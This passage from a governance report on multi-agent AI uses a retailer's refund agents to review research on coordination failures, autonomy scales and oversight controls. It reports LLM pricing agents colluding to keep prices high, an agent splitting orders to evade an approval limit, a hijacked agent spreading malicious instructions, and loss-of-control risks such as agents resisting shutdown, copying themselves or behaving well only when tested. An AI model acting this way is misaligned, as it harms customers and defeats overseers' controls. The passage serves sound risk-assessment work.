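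Separate guidance on hosting is still useful because a framework could set out the common tasks once. Agreeing on notice of updates, getting access to logs and planning for an outage involve much the same work for a chatbot as for a group of agents. But these tasks should be in addition to whatever the framework requires for the agents. The retailer needs advice on both its suppliers and what passes between its agents, and it would lose one or the other if it had to pick a single category.

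### When the host updates the model

Suppose the host replaces its model with a version that does better on the host's own tests but applies the returns policy more leniently. The support agent starts proposing full refunds where it used to propose half. Most of these refunds are below $200, so no employee sees them. The fraud-check agent runs on the same model, so the same update may also have made it less likely to object.

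The retailer has to notice the problem first, because the host doesn't know what the retailer considers a correct refund. It can keep a fixed set of old complaints and regularly run them through the system with payments switched off. Suppose the support agent normally proposes a full refund for 300 of 500 complaints, or 60%. If the model hasn't changed and each answer varies independently, two runs would differ by more than about six percentage points at most about one time in twenty. A jump to 335 full refunds, or 67%, would be a good reason to investigate. A two-point shift could easily go unnoticed but might still be expensive over thousands of refunds.

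Next the retailer has to limit the damage. It can lower the approval limit from $200 to zero, so that an employee checks every refund, or halt payments and leave the chat running. It can make either change in its own software without the host's help. If the retailer had prepared the contingency plan that NIST describes under Govern 6, its staff would know who could order these changes.

The retailer needs the host's cooperation to find the cause, and may also need it to return to the old version. The six agencies recommend that systems have a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours", and they direct this advice mainly to developers and vendors. The advice applies to the retailer because it developed its own agents. But on its own, the retailer can restore only its earlier instructions and tool settings. It can't restore the old model, which is the most important part of the system,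 unless the host still offers it.

Before raising the limit again, the retailer should review the system as it would after making a major change itself. IMDA cites model updates as an example of a material change, which may need a full governance review, while a small edit to an agent's instructions may need only a light one. The review should cover the three agents together, because the fraud check may need stricter instructions to suit the new model.

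Other arrangements would shift some of this work:

| Arrangement | Who can restore the old model | Who holds the agents' records | Who can stop payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agents on a downloaded model | The retailer, if it kept a copy | The retailer | The retailer |
| Retailer's agents on a hosted model | The host | The retailer, apart from the host's internal logs | The retailer |
| Retailer's agents on another company's platform and a hosted model | The host | Largely the platform provider | The retailer, and perhaps the platform provider |
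| Finished agents rented from a vendor | The vendor or the vendor's own host | The vendor | The vendor, and the retailer if it controls the link to its bank |

The contract determines whether the retailer can recover the overpayments from a supplier. IMDA's suggested contract terms do not specifically mention notice of model updates. For the refund system, the most useful addition may be a requirement that the host give notice of updates and keep both the old and new versions running for a period. The retailer could then test the new model on its 500 complaints before using it for customers' refunds.

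## Research on what changes when several agents interact

A framework needs a separate category for multi-agent systems only if agents together cause problems that a company would miss by assessing each agent alone. NIST seems to assume such problems exist, since its overlay project lists multi-agent systems as a separate use case.

Research from 2024 to 2026 gives good reasons to test agents together, but much less support for the idea that a system becomes riskier simply because it has more agents. In controlled comparisons, results varied widely with the task and with how the agents checked one another's work.

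### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The broadest account comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together. The retailer's support and payment agents might both retry a failed refund, so that the customer gets the money twice.
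- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might each hold out for better terms until the stock has gone elsewhere.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The pricing agents of two rival shops might keep prices high.

Singapore's framework for agents later adopted these risk types. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. The retail examples here are illustrations:

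| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | The support agent doesn't know that a customer has already had a refund |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group's behaviour | A new link to the loyalty scheme lets one wrong refund trigger a wrong bonus too |
| Selection pressures | Training or customer choice favours undesirable behaviour | The retailer keeps whichever support agent closes complaints fastest, and it is the most generous one |
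| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two pricing agents keep reacting to each other's last price |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others have reason to believe | A purchasing agent turns down a good offer because it can't rely on the delivery date |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no single agent has | Several harmless tools together allow a fraud that none of them could carry out |
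| Multi-agent security | The group is open to new kinds of attack | A hijacked support agent sends false proposals to the others |

Hammond and colleagues argue that the risks of multi-agent systems are distinct from those of single agents. An agent that serves its owner faithfully can still conflict with another owner's agent if the owners' interests differ. Small errors that would be acceptable in one system may also compound across a network of agents.

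The paper supports its list with real events, earlier research and some new experiments. But it was written in early 2025, when, by its account, systems of advanced agents were still rare and many of those in use ran in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. The list therefore helps a company decide what to look for, but it doesn't show how often any of these failures will happen.

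### Failure modes inside one organisation

Much of Hammond and colleagues' list concerns agents with different owners. The retailer owns all three of its refund agents, which is the situation that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined with government support. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case:

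- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's mistake passes unchallenged to the next. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents then order the materials, book overtime and hire lorries.
- **Communication failures:** agents understand a message differently. An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another tells the public that the power is back.
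- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on the same model share its blind spots. Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme.
- **Conformity bias:** agents go along with one another's errors. A panel of strategy agents adopts the first speaker's preference for social media and drops better options.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent fails to take account of what others know or will do. One agent orders extra stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price so far that demand collapses.
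- **Mixed motives:** agents pursue targets that pull against each other. A stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 to avoid an approval limit of $10,000 that a cash-flow agent has imposed.

The split purchases resemble the retailer's $450 claim paid as three refunds of $150.

Reid and colleagues also judge how exposed each design is to the six problems. In their scheme, a single agent faces only the reliability problem. All six problems apply, to differing degrees, when an orchestrator directs specialised agents, when a swarm works on a shared task, or when departments run separate agents that each have an ongoing job. These ratings are based on expert judgement, not measured failure rates.

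The refund system doesn't fully match any of these designs. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which software runs a series of model calls in a fixed order. If the retailer's code always sends a proposal from support to fraud check to payment, parts of the system look more like a workflow. Reid and colleagues note that errors can cascade through workflows too, so the retailer gains little by debating which term applies.

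### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each of which exposes the organisation to a little more harm than the one before. The retailer could apply them as follows:

1. **Simulation:** the real agents handle invented complaints in a virtual shop, many times over, because the same complaint can produce different results.
2. **Sandbox:** the agents work with realistic orders and software but have no connection to the bank.
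3. **Pilot:** the agents handle a small number of real refunds, with more employees watching than usual.
4. **Full use with monitoring:** staff look for known failures and have a way to report new ones.

If the results of a later stage contradict those of an earlier one, the retailer should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once employees step back.

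Simulations also tend to be simpler than real life. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If 2% of simulated refunds were wrong and the retailer chose a factor of three, it would plan for 6% of real refunds to be wrong. They give no standard factor, so the result depends heavily on the retailer's judgement.

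Some of their tests apply only to groups of agents. The retailer could insert a faulty agent and see how far its errors spread, or tell the fraud-check agent that the other agents have approved a false claim and see whether it approves the claim too. It could also give all three agents the same difficult cases to see whether they miss the same ones. It should compare the whole system with a single agent doing the same work, since otherwise it can't tell whether dividing the work helped.

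### Failures in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs on seven software toolkits for building multi-agent systems. They defined 14 types of failure by closely reading 150 records, and the annotators agreed well on how to apply these types (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Problems in the system's design, such as unclear instructions or badly defined roles, made up 44.2% of the failures. Problems between agents accounted for 32.3%, and missing or poor checking of the result for 23.5%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives similar shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for an earlier version of the study, which had just over 200 records.

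About a third of the problems arise between agents, and only these require more than one agent by definition. A single agent can also have unclear instructions or finish without checking its work. The shares don't show whether one agent would have done better on the same tasks.

The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, but they ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so those rates are out of date. The types of failure may stay relevant for longer. Redesigning the systems raised success by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another, which suggests that the models were not the only cause of the failures.

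Two case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show such failures in forecasting. In one, agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a correct minority out of its view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The retailer's payment agent could make the same mistake by treating the fraud check as proof that the purchase took place.

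A newer classification, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to study how errors spread, but it leaves out conversations in which agents misunderstood each other and still answered correctly.

### Comparisons with a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest controlled comparison. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using the same tools and instructions and a similar computing budget. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work and programming.

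On average the multi-agent systems did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the average hides very large differences:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Multi-agent design | Its success rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Orchestrator directing others | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Agents debating as equals | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Agents debating as equals | 66.4% | +5.6% |
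| Fixing software | 52.2% | Orchestrator directing others | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | Agents working separately | 17.0% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. The planning task, making objects in the game Minecraft, was harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. The agents used much of their budget on that task passing each other information that a single agent would already have had.

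Extra agents also tended to help less once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, one of the study's more robust findings. The study tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models will pass that mark on more tasks, so the case for adding agents purely to improve accuracy may weaken.

Each trial used an average of 4,800 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word), which the agents had to share. A company that pays for more tokens could see different results, but a fair comparison would give a single agent the larger budget too.

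*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems across three model families. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to catch up when a single agent has trouble using all the information it is given.

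Many earlier studies compared a group of agents with a single attempt by one model, which gave the group an unfair advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies. The group had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but its advantage disappeared in 53 of these when the single model could combine several attempts, for example by a vote. In one of the studies, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single attempt, 71.5% for five agents debating and 74.7% for a simple vote among five separate answers.

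When every agent starts with the same information, debate can't add facts that none of them had, however much effort they spend on it. The retailer's fraud-check agent can add facts because it reads a customer history that the support agent doesn't see. But separate information doesn't guarantee success. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among four answers.

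These studies mostly measure whether a system finishes its task. They don't show how much harm its failures cause. A risk manager might accept a system that completes slightly fewer refunds if it rarely pays the wrong person.

### How errors build up

If each agent in a chain does its step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of steps. For the retailer's three agents, this is 0.95³, or about 86%, so roughly 143 of every 1,000 refunds would involve a mistake. For ten steps, the chance falls to about 60%.

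Checking changes the result, and so does sharing a model:

| Arrangement | All three steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checking | 86% | 60% |
| A checker finds and corrects 80% of errors at each step | 97% | 90% |
| Three independent agents vote on each step | 98% | 93% |
| The checker never sees half of the errors, and corrects 80% of the rest | 91% | 74% |
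| Every step fails on the same 5% of cases, no checking | 95% | 95% |

A checker that corrects 80% of errors reduces the error rate at each step from 5% to 1%. If it runs on the same model as the agent it checks, it may miss some of the same errors that the agent does. If it can't detect half of the errors and corrects 80% of the rest, the error rate is 3%.

In the last row, the agents all fail on the same cases. Fewer refunds go wrong than if their errors were independent, because the mistakes fall on the same customers. But a checker that also fails on those cases would find none of the mistakes, and a vote would leave accuracy at 95%.

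The 80% figure is an assumption. In Kim and colleagues' tests, designs in which agents checked each other reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%. A reduction of that size would raise the chance of completing ten steps correctly only from 60% to about 67%.

Kim and colleagues also report that, by one measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. This measure uses the text the agents produced to estimate the extra work that poor coordination causes. The error rate for whole tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The estimate of extra work did not by itself predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs.

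The connections between agents affect how errors spread. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In a chain, the error moved forward one step at a time. When an agent received messages from several others, repeated mentions made it more likely to accept the error, especially if the error was not corrected early.

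Talking to other agents can also make a good agent less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two probabilities: *a*, the chance that a wrong agent becomes right after a round of discussion, and *b*, the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If both stay constant, discussion lowers accuracy whenever the agents' initial accuracy is above *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 30% and *b* is 5%, the threshold is about 86%. Agents that start at 70% accuracy would rise to 75.5% after one round. Agents that start at 95% would fall to about 92%, because many more of them start with a correct answer and could switch to a wrong one. The retailer might get better results if the fraud-check agent reached its own decision before seeing the support agent's reasons.

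### Pricing agents that kept prices high

Pricing experiments give the clearest evidence of behaviour that tests on one agent would miss. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two competing firms each used a GPT-4 agent to choose its price. The agents set prices 300 times in each run. They could see both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, but had no other way to communicate.

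The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, but did not tell it to cooperate with its rival or avoid a price war. Prices still settled well above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single round.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times.

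The researchers also tested why this happened. The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, and some plans mentioned avoiding price wars. When the researchers rewound a run and inserted such a plan, the agent set a higher price than before. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, which made undercutting less attractive.

The original runs date from late 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was still above the competitive level. It was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price (1.47) to the monopoly price (1.92).

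Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the harm to customers. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried several models as the only seller in a market, and they chose GPT-4 because it reliably found the most profitable price. That same skill harmed customers when two such agents sold in the same market.

Other language-model agents have divided up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues in which simulated firms selling several products came to specialise in different ones, again without communicating directly.

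Real markets may be less favourable to collusion between AI agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a pricing model to show that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting now. Collusion also becomes harder with more firms, in both economic theory and laboratory experiments. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two agents had different instructions, but the agent with the more competitive instructions earned more, which gives firms a reason to switch to those instructions.

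Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, although it concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. A retailer following a voluntary framework could test its own pricing agent thoroughly and still miss this effect, because it doesn't control its rival's agent. The retailer could at least test its agent against copies of itself and other models.

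### The case against a separate category

Many failures in multi-agent systems have ordinary causes. *MASLab* (2025) examined one system's errors on three sets of questions, using a fairly small model. Between 22% and 57% of the failures occurred because the model didn't produce its answer in the required format. Programmers can fix many such errors by having the software reject badly formatted messages and request new ones.

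Reports from real deployments look similar. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents that includes agents stuck in loops, endless retries and overspent computing budgets. Software engineers have long set limits on loops and retries, and these limits work for one agent or several.

The chained-error calculation applies equally to one agent taking ten steps, so a long task can go wrong in the same way without a second agent. On this view, a framework should address how many steps a system takes and who checks them, and does not need to address the number of agents.

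The objection is strong against any rule that treats every multi-agent system as high-risk, but weaker against a requirement to test agents together. A single agent can't have coordination failures, such as misread messages. In Kim and colleagues' study, these affected 1.8% of cases under an orchestrator and 12.4% in the most complicated design. Ordinary software testing of one firm's pricing agent also can't reveal how it will respond to a rival's. A framework could cover both problems with a few extra questions for systems whose agents interact, and keep the rest of its advice the same.

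Dividing a task can also make a system safer, since the retailer can keep the agent that reads customers' messages away from the payments.

That protection depends on what the other agents accept. If the payment agent pays whatever the support agent requests, an attacker who controls the support agent effectively also controls the payments. The payment software should therefore confirm for itself that the order exists, that the fraud check cleared the claim, and that total refunds paid on the claim are still below $200.

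## Autonomy scales and the Berkeley agent profile

Two systems with the same number of agents can differ greatly in what they do before a person steps in. The retailer's three agents can pay a $150 refund without anyone reviewing it, but they would have far less freedom if an employee had to approve every payment. Chan and colleagues suggested grading agents by degree in 2023, and several groups of researchers proposed specific levels in 2025 and early 2026. A profile from the University of California, Berkeley then used levels of autonomy to help decide which safeguards an agent needs.

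### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, sets out five levels according to the user's role. The refund examples here are illustrations:

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Example |
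|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | An employee handles a complaint and asks the agent to find the order |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the employee writes to the customer |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice | The agent handles the complaint but asks how generous to be |
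| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action | An employee approves refunds above $200 |
| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agents pay every refund, whatever the amount |

The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent researching the economic impact of generative AI. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At L4, the agent chooses the data on its own and stops only for things like a missing password.

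A high autonomy level does not always mean high risk. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day unsupervised and do little damage.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale for agents that companies build for themselves. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that one product can span several levels. A chat assistant may be at L1 in ordinary conversation and between L3 and L5 during a long research task. Business platforms often work at L1 or L2 while staff are designing an agent, then at L3 to L5 once the agent is running. A company that grades such a platform only during design could therefore seriously underestimate its autonomy.

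### Measuring the level

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches a chosen success rate is at L5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals (L4), then with advice (L3), and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

The assigned level depends on the success rate the tester requires. Suppose the refund system handles 92% of test complaints correctly by itself and 97% when an employee approves the large refunds. It would be at L5 if the tester required 90%, but at L4 if the tester required 95%.

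Assessors could also disagree about who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another agent. Read literally, this definition makes the customer the support agent's user and the support agent the fraud-check agent's user. The employee who approves large refunds isn't a user under this reading. An assessor using it might rate the support agent L3, because it asks customers for details and preferences. Most retailers would probably treat the employee as the user and rate the agent L4.

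*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that other scales grade autonomy by how well the agent performs its task or by the agent's own role, rather than by the user's role. Two agents at "level 3" on different scales may therefore have little in common.

Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. This would be awkward for the retailer, because an update by the company hosting its model could invalidate the certificate.

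### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil can do from what they are allowed to do. ExxonMobil's process for managing AI risk builds on NIST's framework. The paper grades a system's ability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. The ability grade limits the permitted autonomy, and the company chooses a level within that limit after considering the possible harm and whether anyone can reverse the system's actions.

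They describe two systems in use, both with a coordinating agent that directs several specialised ones:

- A system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data has an ability grade of C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions.
- A system that helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year has a grade of C3. ExxonMobil runs it at A2, where it only gives advice, because a wrong decision about equipment in a well may be impossible to undo.

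Each specialised agent in the data-repair system would have rated only C3 by itself, but the whole system rated C4 because it could break a goal into steps and pass them between agents. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend grading the complete system, which is consistent with the research on testing agents together.

Assessors are most likely to disagree about reversibility. Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible, but they also warn that an unsupervised repair could introduce errors into other data without anyone noticing. An assessor who gave more weight to that warning might not allow A3. The refund system poses a similar problem because the retailer can ask a customer to return an overpayment but may never get it back.

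### Four dimensions

A single grade for autonomy leaves out what the agent can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, which together form an "agentic profile":

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible measure | Likely grade for the refund system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without outside direction | Levels adapted from those for self-driving cars | 3 or 4 |
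| Efficacy | Changing the surroundings | How far the agent's actions influence what it later observes | 2 or 3 |
| Goal complexity | Breaking a goal into parts and balancing them | Length of the plan, compared with a person's | 3 |
| Generality | Working across different kinds of task | The range of tasks it performs well enough | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude gets 3, so the two would need very different safeguards.

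The efficacy grade combines the size of an agent's impact with the type of environment. An agent with limited impact gets 1 in a simulation, 2 where people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 in the physical world. Greater impact adds one or two points, and an agent that only observes gets 0 in every environment.

A bank transfer doesn't fit any of these environments well. No person carries out the payment agent's instructions, but the agent doesn't move physical objects either, so one assessor might give it 2 and another 3. The autonomy grade is also uncertain, because the $200 limit fits both level 3, which describes a system that needs a person's input for critical decisions, and level 4, which describes one that works alone in certain circumstances.

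Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy grades as initial guidance and say that choosing and validating measures for all four dimensions will take considerable work. They also recommend reassessing agents regularly, because a new tool or a different use can change the profile even when the model stays the same.

### Changing controls at a threshold

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, propose following a system as it moves along three axes. Decision authority is who makes the decisions. Process autonomy is how independently the system works, and accountability configuration is how people and organisations share responsibility for the results. When a system crosses a threshold, its controls should change. Engin and Hand give four examples, which the refund system can illustrate:

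| Threshold | Change in oversight | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| People can no longer check every output | Audit samples and improve the handling of exceptions | Employees review a random selection of small refunds |
| Understanding how the system works is no longer enough | Check the results | Staff compare refunds with the goods that customers returned |
| The system starts deciding instead of recommending | Strengthen the power to override it and make responsibilities formal | A named manager can halt payments |
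| Group behaviour emerges from several agents | Monitor the whole network | Staff track total refunds on each claim across all three agents |

Engin and Hand compare this to credit scoring. A bank keeps measuring borrowers the same way, but it can raise or lower the score it requires for a loan when the economy changes.

For AI, Engin and Hand suggest building each measure from several components. Authority could include who has final approval and who can override the system. Autonomy could include the share of decisions made without approval, and accountability could include how easily someone can trace and correct a decision. They leave validating these measures to future research, so two assessors could weight the components differently and place the same system on opposite sides of a threshold.

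Formal authority may also differ from what happens in practice. If employees approve 398 of 400 large refunds, one assessor might conclude that the employees decide, and another that they are signing off the agents' decisions. The approval rate alone doesn't show which is right, because the proposals may have been good. The retailer could find out by slipping some wrong proposals into the queue and counting how many the employees reject.

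Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, find the approach appealing in principle but hard to use, because it depends on accurate measurements and well-chosen thresholds. Their own framework, developed largely at Singapore's government technology agency, lists what a system can do and links each ability to risks and controls. One listed ability, "Business Transactions", plainly covers the payment agent. Assessors should find it easier to agree on whether a system has this ability than on a score for its authority. But a system with a $20 limit has the same ability as one with a $20,000 limit, so the retailer would still have to consider the amount.

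### The Berkeley agent profile

In February 2026 Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. This voluntary profile extends the four functions of NIST's framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes it in detail.

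Under Govern, organisations should write policies on which decisions an agent may make, which tools it may use and whether it may set its own goals. Oversight should increase with the agent's autonomy, which the profile grades from L0 (a person has direct control) to L5 (the user only observes). Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. Buyers should ask suppliers to disclose an agent's level, and should include safeguards for agents in their contracts.

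Under Map, the profile sorts risks into seven groups. Several appear in earlier guidance, including discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation and misuse, but the profile describes how agents can make them worse. For example, an agent with long-term memory is more likely to leak personal data. The most severe group, loss of control, includes agents that act too fast for people to monitor, resist shutdown, copy themselves or behave well only when they detect a test. NIST's Generative AI Profile had no separate category for these loss-of-control risks.

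Under Measure, organisations should test agents in difficult conditions, such as a partial system failure or a tight deadline, and compare their results with people's where possible. Under Manage, they should give each agent only the access it needs and require approval before it communicates with the outside world. Software can monitor routine actions, while people review unusual or high-stakes ones and a senior committee handles the most critical. If nobody can adequately follow an agent's reasoning, the organisation should treat the agent as untrusted and confine it.

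Much of this would be useful to the retailer. Its system is close to L4 on the Knight scale, and the profile's safeguards for that level would give staff a way to stop payments and a record of what each agent did. But some of the loss-of-control guidance would matter far more to a company running powerful agents with broad access than to a retailer paying small refunds.

For multi-agent systems, the profile warns that an agent that seems safe alone may cause harm when working alongside others, and that a malicious instruction can spread between agents like a computer worm. It recommends that organisations compare the group's performance with that of individual agents working on parts of the same task. It also recommends limiting what agents can share, keeping their traffic separate from other traffic, and not rewarding an agent only for beating the others, since it might learn to sabotage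 them.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the profile's controls, although its author promotes a competing catalogue. One objection is that the profile's checkpoints, which can depend on the number of actions or the time since a person last looked, may come too late. This is fair criticism of those triggers, but the profile also calls for checking an agent's plans before it carries them out.

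The objection about shutdown is stronger. Stopping one agent doesn't stop the work it has already handed to other agents, so a stop order should reach them too, as Shavit and colleagues advised.

The Berkeley agent profile acknowledges that definitions of agents vary and that many methods for measuring risk are immature, particularly for deception and for behaviour that emerges from groups of agents. Managing agents also takes more resources than managing other general-purpose AI, and competition may discourage companies from spending the money. The detailed logs it recommends as a safeguard can also become a form of surveillance.

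### Raising the refund limit

Suppose the retailer pays 1,000 refunds a week, worth $120,000 in total. Of these, 900 are for $200 or less and average $60. Another 80 are for between $200 and $1,000 and average $450, and the remaining 20 average $1,500. On the Knight scale, with the employee as the user, raising the limit has the following effect:

| Approval limit | Refunds paid without approval | Money paid without approval | Level |
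|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% | L4 or lower |
| $200 | 90% | 45% | L4 |
| $1,000 | 98% | 75% | L4 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | L5, if employees can only watch or shut the system down |

The agent's autonomy level is debatable when the limit is $0. The employee is an approver, which suggests L4, but Feng and colleagues also say that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

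Raising the limit from $200 to $1,000 doesn't change the level, though the amount paid without approval rises from $54,000 to $90,000 a week. Engin and Hand's decision authority axis would reflect the change. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from the authority people delegate to it. The higher limit gives the agents more authority without changing how they work.

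The retailer should therefore add controls even though the level is the same. Random checks might not be enough, because if 10 of the 980 unapproved refunds were wrong, a random check of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of finding any. Employees could instead review all 80 refunds between $200 and $1,000 soon after payment, because those carry most of the additional risk.

### Scales and fixed classes

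Scales suit systems whose permissions change. ExxonMobil can move its data-repair system from A3 to A2 without reassessing the system's ability, and the retailer can lower its limit during an incident without reclassifying anything. Singapore's framework also assesses agents by degree, based on their range of actions and their autonomy.

Fixed classes are easier to audit. An auditor can usually see from a system's design whether several agents exchange messages, even if definitions of an agent differ in borderline cases. Judging whether an employee is a consultant or an approver takes more interpretation, and there is little evidence on how often assessors agree. Staufer and colleagues found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries in their index, but that figure covers all recorded information, including prices and release dates. Zheng and colleagues leave how assessments vary to future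 work.

A scale also needs cut-offs before it can trigger any requirement, and these divide it into classes again. The Berkeley profile, for example, calls for extra safeguards at L4 and L5. Engin and Hand accept that regulators need categories, and they suggest using fixed risk tiers for the basic requirements and their axes for adjustments within each tier. They answer critics who want certainty by saying that companies would know the current thresholds and the process for changing them. That may satisfy a regulator, but a supplier with a three-year fixed price will want to know that its obligations won't change during that time.

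For contracts, stating the permissions themselves is often simpler. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, observe that developers tend to bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts and software settings. They propose a written policy with tiers of authority. The retailer's policy could say that the system may pay up to $200 per claim, that an employee must approve anything more, and that only the payment agent may send money. An auditor could check each of these rules in the payment software without deciding whether the system is at L3 or L4.

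The retailer would still need to record that its agents interact. The system stays at L4 even when a large claim is split into small refunds, so an autonomy grade alone would not give anyone a reason to test the agents together.

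## Singapore's framework for agentic AI

An organisation that follows Singapore's framework assesses an agent's permissions as well as its autonomy. Raising an agent's refund limit from $200 to $1,000 would therefore count as an increase in risk, even if employees kept the same role as approvers.

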